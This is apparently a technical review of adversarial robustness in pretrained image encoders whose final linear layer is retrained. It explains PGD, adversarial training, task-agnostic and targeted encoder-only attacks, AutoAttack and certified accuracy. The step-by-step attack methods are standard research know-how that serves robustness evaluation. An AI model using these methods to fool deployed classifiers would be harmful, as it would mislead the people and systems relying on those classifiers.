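# Adversarial robustness of pretrained representations when the final linear layer is retrained

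## What are pretrained features, linear heads and adversarial examples?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify an input correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause an error. The standard defences assume that one team trains the whole network for one task. But many image classifiers are now built in two stages. One organisation trains a large network on a large collection of images and releases it. A downstream user then trains a new final layer for their own task, perhaps with a few thousand labelled examples, to replace the original one. The classifier's robustness now depends on both parties, and the first does not know what the second will want to classify.

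### The feature extractor and the linear head

Cut the network just before its last layer. The part before the cut is the feature extractor, or encoder, $g$. It turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers, the features (many papers call the vector a representation). The part after the cut is the linear head, a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per class. The whole classifier is

$$f(x) = W\,g(x),$$

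and the score of class $j$ is $W_j\,g(x)$, the sum of the features weighted by row $j$. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, write the model in this form. It matches what people do in practice: as Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) point out in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, users of transfer learning and self-supervised learning keep the layers up to the features and retrain the final linear one. So $g$ stays and $W$ goes.

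The linear head is a small part of the network. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this literature, $g$ has about 23.5 million parameters and outputs 2,048 features. A new head for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, has 10 × 2,048 = 20,480 weights, less than a thousandth of the network.

### Where the features come from

The older route is supervised pretraining. People label every image, and training adjusts $g$ and $W$ together to reduce the cross-entropy loss

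$$\ell(f(x),y) = -\log\frac{e^{f(x)_y}}{\sum_j e^{f(x)_j}},$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The loss falls as the correct score rises above the others. The usual training set is ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories. Afterwards the thousand-row $W$ is of no use to someone whose classes are different, and the user drops it.

Self-supervised pretraining needs no human labels, because the training task comes from the images themselves. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the standard example of the contrastive kind. For each of the $N$ images in a batch, the method makes two altered copies, or views, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns every view into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the features into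 a shorter vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is again cross-entropy, but the task is now to identify which of the other views came from the same photograph. With the default batch of 4,096 images, there are 8,191 candidates, and one is correct.

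After pretraining, the user also discards the projection head. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on the features $g(x)$ beat one trained on $z$ by more than 10 percentage points, even though the loss acts on $z$. They conjecture that the projection head removes information about whatever the random alterations change, such as colour or orientation, which a later task may need. To test this, they trained small networks to predict how far an image had been rotated. The networks reached 67.6% accuracy from the features and 25.6% from the projection head's output, where guessing gives 25%.

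Non-contrastive methods do not use negative examples. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing et al., 2021), for instance, uses a loss that pushes the matrix of correlations between the output units for one view and those for the other towards the identity, so that matching units agree and different units do not duplicate one another. Here too the loss acts on the output of a projection head that later users discard.

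These methods quickly caught up with supervised pretraining. Chen and colleagues report that a linear classifier on SimCLR features from a ResNet-50 reached 69.3% on ImageNet, against 76.5% for a supervised ResNet-50, and that making the self-supervised network four times wider closed the gap. Training sets have since grown much larger. Meta trained its DINOv3 encoders on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, according to *Stranger Things* (2026), a study of how classifiers handle objects in unusual surroundings.

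### Linear probing and full fine-tuning

A downstream user can adapt a pretrained $g$ in two main ways, which *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares. Linear probing freezes $g$ and fits only a new $W$ to the downstream data. Full fine-tuning attaches a new head to the pretrained $g$ and updates both by gradient descent.

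Probing takes little compute because the encoder has to process each training image (or each altered copy of it) only once. In a typical case, *CanViT* (2026) trained ImageNet heads for five smaller DINOv3 models because Meta had released one only for the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran the encoders over the images, stored the feature vectors and trained the heads on those vectors.

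Probing is also a way to evaluate pretrained features. Since the encoder $g$ does not change, a weakness that remains after every attempt to train a better head must lie in the features, and *Stranger Things* used probing on DINOv3 for that reason. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) also prioritized probing when comparing pretraining methods, because a frozen encoder makes the comparison fairer.

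Full fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on the task itself than linear probing. With the widest SimCLR network, Chen and colleagues measured 95.3% on CIFAR-10 with linear probing and 98.6% with fine-tuning. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models, the figures were 60.0% and 92.1%. On a dataset of textures, however, the fine-tuned model scored about one percentage point lower. Better encoders have also left less room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 95.0% on Stanford Cars from linear probing alone, though with a far larger network.

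Fine-tuning can also damage pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues compared it with linear probing on ten pairs of datasets in which the test images came from a different source than the training images. Fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like those in training, compared with 83% for probing, but only 59% on the shifted images, compared with 66% for probing. They attribute the lower accuracy on shifted images to fine-tuning changing the features of inputs that resemble the training data while leaving those of other inputs nearly unchanged, so that the new head suits only the former. Probing first and then fine-tuning did better than either procedure alone on both kinds of images. With weaker pretrained features or a very small shift, plain fine-tuning beat probing on the shifted images as well. These tests covered natural changes in the data, not inputs designed to fool the classifier.

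### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. The standard illustration, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reproduce in their survey *Adversarial Training*, is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice.

A change $\delta$, which turns the input $x$ into $x+\delta$, counts as small if $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is called the budget. The two most common norms are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\ell_2$, the Euclidean length of $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A common choice for CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets each red, green or blue value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. This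 is about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale that most papers use.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, and turning a single pixel from black to white gives one of nearly the same length, 1.73. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, however, the second perturbation is about 32 times the budget of 8/255. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the norm and the budget.

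Ordinary pretraining does not make a model robust, whether or not it uses labels. Çağatan and colleagues froze eight pretrained ResNet-50 encoders, one supervised and seven self-supervised, and attacked the resulting ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5% for the supervised encoder and from 74.6% to 40.5% for the most robust self-supervised one. The accuracies under attack are averages over several kinds of attack, so they don't correspond to a single attack budget, but all eight encoders lost at least 46% of their original accuracy.

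### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker needs the network's weights and the correct label. In the $\ell_\infty$ version the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
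2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the valid range, and return to step 2.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^t),y))\big).$$

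An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues argue that it comes close, at least among attacks that rely on gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Measured accuracy still depends on the strength of the attack. At a budget of 8/255, one of their networks kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack, is therefore always specific to an attack as well as a budget.

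### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each update the procedure first finds a damaging change to every image in the batch, then adjusts the network to classify the changed images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation over a maximisation. They treat all the network's parameters as one block; with the head written separately the problem reads

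$$\min_{g,\,W}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(W\,g(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and PGD approximates it. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. A head and a set of labels enter at both levels. In the outer problem they define the error that training reduces. In the inner problem they steer the attack, as the gradient for the cross-entropy loss shows:

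$$\nabla_x\,\ell = J_g(x)^{\top}\,W^{\top}\,(\pi - e_y).$$

Here $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, $\pi$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. So $g$ learns to withstand the pixel changes that hurt this $W$ on these labels, but a downstream user will replace both $W$ and the labels.

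Adversarial training works for a network that one team trains and deploys whole, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). A wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with seven PGD steps per update. The 45.8% above is the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the twenty-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that training on examples from FGSM, a weaker attack, at this budget gave no robustness to PGD.

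In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier defence that adds random noise to the training images and found that it had 0.15% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. They also reported that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

The same paper introduced TRADES, a variant that separates accuracy from smoothness:

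$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions on clean images. The second, the smoothness term, penalises changes in the prediction anywhere within the budget, whether or not the prediction is correct. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Raising the weight $1/\lambda$ from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. Zhang and colleagues note that the smoothness term can be computed on unlabelled images, since the label $y$ appears only in the first term. The smoothness term still needs a linear head, because it compares class predictions, and a network has none until some $W$ turns its features into scores.

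## How are pretrained feature extractors attacked, and how is their robustness measured?

The PGD attacks described so far assume the attacker has the whole classifier, including the head. But the weights of a pretrained encoder $g$ are often public, so an attacker can use them without seeing the head that a downstream user trains. An encoder's apparent robustness therefore depends on what the attacker knows, and also on the test researchers choose.

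### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker knows, what they may change and what they want. A white-box attacker has full access to the classifier and knows the correct label, both of which PGD requires. Researchers test most defences against this attacker because a classifier that withstands it also withstands attackers who know less.

A query-only (or black-box) attacker sends images to the classifier and sees either the scores of all classes or only the winning label. Square Attack, for example, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that move the scores toward a wrong answer. When Çağatan and colleagues ran it on their eight ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell to between 0.9% and 4.5%. Another query-only method, SPSA, estimates a gradient from the scores of randomly altered images, and it left accuracy between 63% and 70%. So an attack can succeed without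 access to the weights, and high accuracy against one query-only attack is weak evidence of safety.

An encoder-only attacker has $g$ but not $W$, and may not know the downstream task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes the typical case, in which the attacker downloads a public encoder and crafts images meant to mislead any classifier built on it. The attacker prepares the images offline, and the same images can work against many users. Papers call such attacks task-agnostic or downstream-agnostic.

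### Why an attack on the features alone can succeed

Take the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$. The gap between their scores is $(W_y - W_j)\,g(x)$. A perturbation $\delta$ displaces the features by $\Delta = g(x+\delta) - g(x)$ and changes the gap by $(W_y - W_j)\,\Delta$. The classifier errs once this change outweighs the original gap. An attacker who does not know $W$ cannot aim $\Delta$ at a particular rival, but can make it large. (The adversarial sensitivity, or AS, score averages the largest possible displacement over inputs.)

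A large feature displacement does not guarantee an error, because a ten-class linear head's decision depends only on the differences between its ten weight rows. Those differences span at most nine dimensions, so in a 2,048-dimensional feature space, a displacement orthogonal to them changes no decision. The attacker therefore does better to choose a displacement that would cause errors with most heads.

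Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, do this with the angle between feature vectors. They first compute the average feature vector $\mu$ over a set of images. PGD then searches for the $\delta$ within the budget that minimises

$$\cos\big(g(x+\delta)-\mu,\; g(x)-\mu\big).$$

Suppose the search reaches the minimum of $-1$. The new features are then $\mu - c\,(g(x)-\mu)$ for some $c>0$, and the score of class $j$ becomes $W_j\,\mu - c\,W_j(g(x)-\mu)$. If the head scores all classes about equally at the average vector $\mu$, the class that ranked highest now ranks lowest, whatever $W$ is. Real attacks may not reach $-1$, and real heads do not score all classes equally at $\mu$, so the argument explains a tendency but does not prove that the ranking reverses for a particular head.

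A targeted attack has firmer logic. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, pick a "threat image" $x_t$ and look for a small change that gives $x$ nearly the same features:

$$\|g(x_t) - g(x+\delta)\|_2 \le \eta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The gap between the altered image's scores for any two classes $y$ and $j$ is then within $\|W_y - W_j\|_2\,\eta$ of the same gap for the threat image. If the two images have identical feature vectors, no head, linear or not, can tell them apart, so retraining the head does not help.

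### What these attacks achieved

Pulfer and colleagues studied 18 vision transformers, with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, from seven families of self-supervised pretraining. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and outputs one vector for each patch (the patch tokens) and one for the whole image (the class token). The researchers ran 50 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and compared attacks at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.55/255.

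Their main comparison uses the small version of DINOv2 with a frozen encoder and separate heads for classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel) on the Pascal VOC dataset. Without an attack, classification accuracy was 96.3% and segmentation mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, was 81.4. An attack on the patch tokens, with no access to either head, cut these to 0.1% and 11.6. A white-box attack on the classification head cut them to 0.0% and 19.8, and one on the segmentation head cut them to 40.6% and 9.2. Knowing the head helped the attacker slightly on that head's task, but the attack on the features did more damage across the two tasks.

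The same network kept its classification accuracy above 94% under each of blurring, JPEG compression and doubled brightness. Tests on natural corruptions are therefore weak evidence of security against attacks.

The attacks also damaged systems with much larger parts downstream. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and its accuracy on a version of ImageNet fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. PaliGemma combines an image encoder with a language model that writes captions and answers questions. Attacking only the image encoder cut its captioning score (CIDEr) from 131.4 to 16.4. Its accuracy on yes/no questions, where guessing gets about half right, fell from 95.9% to 76.0%.

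For the targeted attack, Lei and colleagues trained a small network, the generator, to produce a tailored perturbation for any image it receives, instead of optimising each image separately. They tested it on ten ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often the downstream classifier assigned an altered image to the threat image's class. Random guessing among ten classes would give a rate of 10%.

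When the attacker trained the generator on CIFAR-10, the success rate was almost exactly 100% if the user's task was also CIFAR-10. It averaged 93% on STL10, another ten-class image dataset, and 61% on a set of animal photographs, with a range of 21% to 98% across encoders. Training the generator on the animal photographs instead raised the averages to 95% or more on all three tasks. So the attack works without the user's data, though the attacker's choice of images matters. A cap on the perturbation and a penalty on its size keep it small, and Lei and colleagues report that giving the penalty less relative weight made the changes noticeable. The success rates depend on this weight and can't be compared directly with Pulfer and colleagues' accuracies.

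Encoder-only attacks predate both papers. Lei, Yang and Zhang trace them to Ban and Dong (2022) and Zhou and colleagues (2023), who crafted perturbations without the pretraining or downstream data.

The two recent studies seem to disagree on whether fine-tuning the encoder helps defend against attacks. Pulfer and colleagues crafted adversarial images on the public encoders and tested them on versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. For DINOv2, accuracy on these images was 0.2% with a frozen encoder, 10.4% after LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on STL10 and still measured average attack success rates between 84% and 100%. They attribute this to how little such training changes the encoder's weights.

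The results may differ because the fine-tuning datasets differ in size. STL10 has 5,000 labelled training images and ImageNet has over 250 times as many, so training on ImageNet moves the encoder much further from the public weights. If this is right, a user with a few thousand labels should expect little protection from fine-tuning. The encoders and attacks also differed, so this explanation is a guess. Even the 92.4% result shows only that perturbations made for the public weights did not transfer to the fine-tuned weights. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could craft new perturbations for them.

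### How vulnerable are ordinary encoders?

Some ordinary encoders might still resist attacks better than others. Çağatan and colleagues extended their comparison of eight frozen ResNet-50 encoders from ImageNet to other classification datasets, segmentation and detection. The table gives each score without attack, then its average under attack, in per cent. The second column averages over linear probes on smaller classification datasets. The detection task is finding people in photographs, scored by mean average precision.

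| Encoder | ImageNet | Other datasets, linear probing | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 80.3 → 37.8 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
| BYOL | 74.6 → 38.9 | 78.7 → 36.6 | 76.7 → 19.0 | 87.4 → 17.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 80.7 → 35.6 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |
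| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 79.2 → 32.4 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 → 37.0 | 79.9 → 37.7 | 77.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 14.0 |
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised encoder in classification, but their figures support a weaker claim. On ImageNet, DINO, SimCLR and SwAV were all less accurate under attack than the supervised encoder. On the other datasets, every self-supervised encoder was more accurate than the supervised one under attack, but most were also several points more accurate before the attack.

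The attack budgets also limit the conclusion. The FGSM and PGD attacks used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.25 and 1, with no unit given. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, yet accuracy under single-step FGSM at that budget was as high as 18%. The unit is therefore probably 1/255 of the pixel range, which makes the budgets 1/32 and 1/8 of the usual 8/255. Under twenty-step PGD at the smaller budget, MoCo v3 had 42.4% accuracy and the supervised encoder had 35.3%. At the larger budget, they had 1.1% and 0.4%, and no encoder exceeded 1.5%.

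This collapse doesn't show in the averages because they mix strong attacks with weak ones. An attack that changes a single pixel left accuracy at 66% to 73%, almost the clean level, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, left at most 0.2%. The segmentation scores have the same problem, since one attack left the score at 70 or above for nearly every encoder and another left it under 0.1. None of these encoders was trained for robustness, and "more robust" here means that a classifier fails at a slightly larger, but still tiny, perturbation.

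When the encoder is frozen, users can learn something about its robustness on their own task from its robustness on another. Across the eight encoders, the relative loss of accuracy under attack on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the relative loss of accuracy under linear probing on other datasets. After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.12 for attacks tailored to each image but was still 0.88 for universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image. Eight encoders are a small sample, and all of them were fragile.

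In segmentation and detection, every encoder lost about three quarters of its score or more. Çağatan and colleagues interpret the similar losses in segmentation as a sign that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation module. Pulfer and colleagues ruined segmentation by attacking only the encoder, which weakens that interpretation, though they used a different kind of network. The similar losses could also mean that all eight encoders are equally easy to break at the attack budgets used.

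### Robust accuracy under AutoAttack

An image counts as robust if the attack fails to find an adversarial example, even when one exists. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two reasons why ordinary PGD misses adversarial examples.

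PGD has two weaknesses. The first is its fixed step size, which the evaluator must choose and which strongly affects the result. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, the factor $\pi - e_y$ in the gradient is nearly zero, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The image then looks robust even though nothing protects it, a problem called gradient masking.

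This failure matters for retrained heads because multiplying $W$ by 1,000 makes every prediction look almost certain without changing any decision. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective, but PGD worked once they divided the class scores by a constant. A user who trains a head for a long time without limiting its weights can produce large scores by accident, and may mistake PGD's failure for robustness.

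Croce and Hein's replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio, does not change when someone rescales or shifts the scores. With $z$ for the scores and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ for the three largest,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

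AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, FAB (which looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class) and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. They propose it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, covers more than 120 defences and lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack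 beside its best known accuracy, which comes from the strongest evaluation so far.

Some downstream tasks have too few classes for AutoAttack's standard settings. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four. Evaluating a two-class head on a pretrained encoder therefore requires replacing the attacks that use these losses.

### Adversarial distance and certified accuracy

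The adversarial distance of a correctly classified image is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get it wrong. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right and whose adversarial distance exceeds $\epsilon$, so a full list of distances gives robust accuracy at every budget. The average distance is much less informative, because a few very stable images can raise it while most images remain fragile.

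Researchers often estimate the distance with a query-based attack. The Tangent Attack needs only the winning label and works in the $\ell_2$ norm:

1. Start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, and move it towards the original until it sits on the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.
2. Try many small random changes around that point and record which ones keep the wrong label. Their average direction estimates which way the boundary faces.
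3. Imagine a small hemisphere centred on the boundary point, on the side where the label is wrong. Find the point where a line from the original image just touches it.
4. Follow that line to the boundary, which gives a wrongly classified image closer to the original, and return to step 2.

If the decision boundary is locally flat, the tangent line reaches it at the shortest distance that any point on the hemisphere allows. The method uses no gradients, so large head weights do not interfere with it. But a closer adversarial example than the one it finds may exist, so the reported distances are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, and the reported values shrink as the attacker uses more queries.

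Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which can underestimate it, and accuracy under attack, which can overestimate it.

A common way to obtain such proofs is randomised smoothing. The user adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times and takes the most frequent prediction. If that class has probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise, the prediction cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

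$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.32. For a CIFAR-10 image this guarantees safety against $\ell_\infty$ changes of about 1.5/255, far less than the usual 8/255. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, which averages over noise, and not to the original one. Because the user estimates $p$ from samples, it holds with high probability instead of certainty. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

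Certified accuracy can underestimate a classifier's robustness because the proof may be loose, while accuracy under attack can overestimate it.

### Three ways to train the head

All these measures need a complete classifier, so anyone testing an encoder must first attach a head. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, distinguish three protocols. Two of them freeze $g$ and train only the head:

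$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{standard linear:}\quad & \min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(W g(x), y)\\
\text{adversarial linear:}\quad & \min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(W g(x+\delta), y)
\end{aligned}
$$

Standard linear fine-tuning, also called linear probing, trains the head only on clean images, so any robustness in the resulting classifier comes from the features. It is the most demanding test of an encoder, and it matches what most downstream users do.

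Adversarial linear fine-tuning, which trains $W$ on adversarial examples, tests whether the features contain enough stable information for some linear head to be robust. An encoder that does well on this test but badly under standard linear fine-tuning probably produces a mixture of stable and fragile features. Unlike clean training, adversarial training favors the stable features even when both kinds predict the label. Fan and colleagues note a large gap between the two protocols in an earlier method for robust contrastive pretraining. Adversarial linear fine-tuning also takes more computation than it appears to, because each attack has to pass through the encoder again, so a user cannot store the features once and reuse them.

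Adversarial full fine-tuning is adversarial training of $g$ and $W$ together, starting from the pretrained weights. It often gives the most robust final classifier, but it is the least informative test of the pretrained features because the fine-tuning itself can produce the robustness. Showing that pretraining helped requires a comparison with adversarial training from random weights on the same task. Fan and colleagues leave out full fine-tuning on clean images because, they argue, it cannot preserve robustness.

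Robust accuracies from different protocols should not be ranked together, because a method that ranks first under adversarial full fine-tuning can be useless to someone who wants to train only a linear head on a frozen encoder.

### Checking a claim of robustness

Even strong standard attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is if they ignore part of it. The evaluator designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence, including any added filter, random step or second encoder. Suppose that a defender tunes a public encoder and finds that most adversarial images made for the original version no longer work. This is useful evidence of robustness against an attacker who has only the original encoder, the case that Lei, Yang and Zhang set out to defend against, but not against an attacker who has the tuned version.

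Five questions catch most of the problems described above:

1. What are the norm, the budget and the pixel scale? "Robust at 1" could mean 1/255 or the whole range of a pixel.
2. Did the attacker have the weights of the final classifier, with every added component, or only those of the public encoder?
3. Is the figure a worst case over strong attacks, such as AutoAttack, or an average that includes weak ones?
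4. Which protocol trained the head, and what did the same protocol give for an ordinary encoder?
5. Does accuracy fall to about zero as the budget grows? An attacker with a large enough budget can turn any image into one of another class, so accuracy that stays high points to a failing attack.

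## Why is standard adversarial training not enough when the final layer is replaced?

Standard adversarial training needs labels and a head to compute its attacks, and self-supervised pretraining has neither. Even when pretraining has both, the user discards the head that shaped the features, and the training objective does not account for the head that replaces it. These problems limit what adversarial training can guarantee, but experiments on how much robustness survives in practice give mixed results.

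### The attack needs labels and a head

Computing the gradient for PGD requires both the head's weights and the correct label. Yang and colleagues argue that standard adversarial training does not apply directly to representation learning because of the need for a final linear head.

Standard adversarial training needs labels and class scores. Contrastive pretraining in the style of SimCLR uses no labels, and its projection head outputs a vector for comparing views instead of class scores. The smoothness term in TRADES doesn't need labels, but it still needs class scores.

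This obstacle does not affect supervised pretraining, because an organisation that trains an encoder on ImageNet has a thousand-class head and a label for every photograph. Self-supervised pretraining lacks such a head, but it can still be made robust, since the attack can maximise another quantity, such as the contrastive loss or the displacement of the features.

### Nothing in the objective covers the next head

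Suppose pretraining uses labels and a head $W$, and a user later trains a different head $V$. Adversarial training is meant to keep the change in the score gaps, $(W_y - W_j)\,\Delta$, too small to cause an error, but it does not limit the feature displacement $\Delta$ itself.

Adversarial training does nothing to prevent a feature displacement orthogonal to every difference $W_y - W_j$, because such a displacement changes neither the loss nor the decision. For a thousand-class ImageNet head on a ResNet-50, these differences span at most 999 of the 2,048 feature dimensions, which leaves at least 1,049 dimensions unprotected. A ten-class pretraining task leaves at least 2,039 unprotected.

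The new head has weight differences of its own. Take one of them, $v = V_a - V_b$, and split it into a part $v_{\parallel}$ that lies in the span of the old differences and a part $v_{\perp}$ that is orthogonal to them. The gap between classes $a$ and $b$ then changes by

$$v\,\Delta = v_{\parallel}\,\Delta + v_{\perp}\,\Delta.$$

Adversarial pretraining trains the network to limit displacements along the old differences, so $v_{\parallel}\,\Delta$ is probably small, at least on images like those in pretraining. It does not limit $v_{\perp}\,\Delta$. A new head is therefore protected only to the extent that it relies on the same combinations of features as the old one, so more robustness should survive when the two tasks are similar.

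The new head also affects robustness through its angle to the features. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the adversarial distance that depends on the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the difference of two rows of the head. Training the new head after pretraining determines that angle. They also found that a penalty on the weights of all layers can act mostly on the original head, which the user then discards.

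### A worked example

Take inputs with three values and an encoder with two features:

$$g(x) = \big(x_1,\; x_2 + 10\,x_3\big).$$

On clean data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_3$ is always 0. The variable $x_3$ represents a pixel pattern that natural images do not contain but an attacker can add.

In pretraining the label is the sign of $x_1$, so the head puts all its weight on the first feature. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the worst an attack can do is move $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9, or from $-1$ to $-0.9$, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 100%. The attack can also change $x_3$, but the head gives the second feature a weight of zero, so the loss doesn't depend on the factor of 10. The gradient of the loss therefore never reduces that factor, however long adversarial training continues.

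The downstream label is the sign of $x_2$. The new head puts its weight on the second feature and classifies all clean inputs correctly, because $x_3 = 0$. Now an attacker takes an input with $x_2 = 1$ and lowers both $x_2$ and $x_3$ by 0.1. The second feature becomes

$$(1 - 0.1) + 10 \times (-0.1) = -0.1,$$

and the prediction flips. The total shift is $0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1$, while every clean input lies at a distance of only 1 from the decision boundary. By symmetry the attacker flips the inputs with $x_2 = -1$ too, and robust accuracy falls to 0%.

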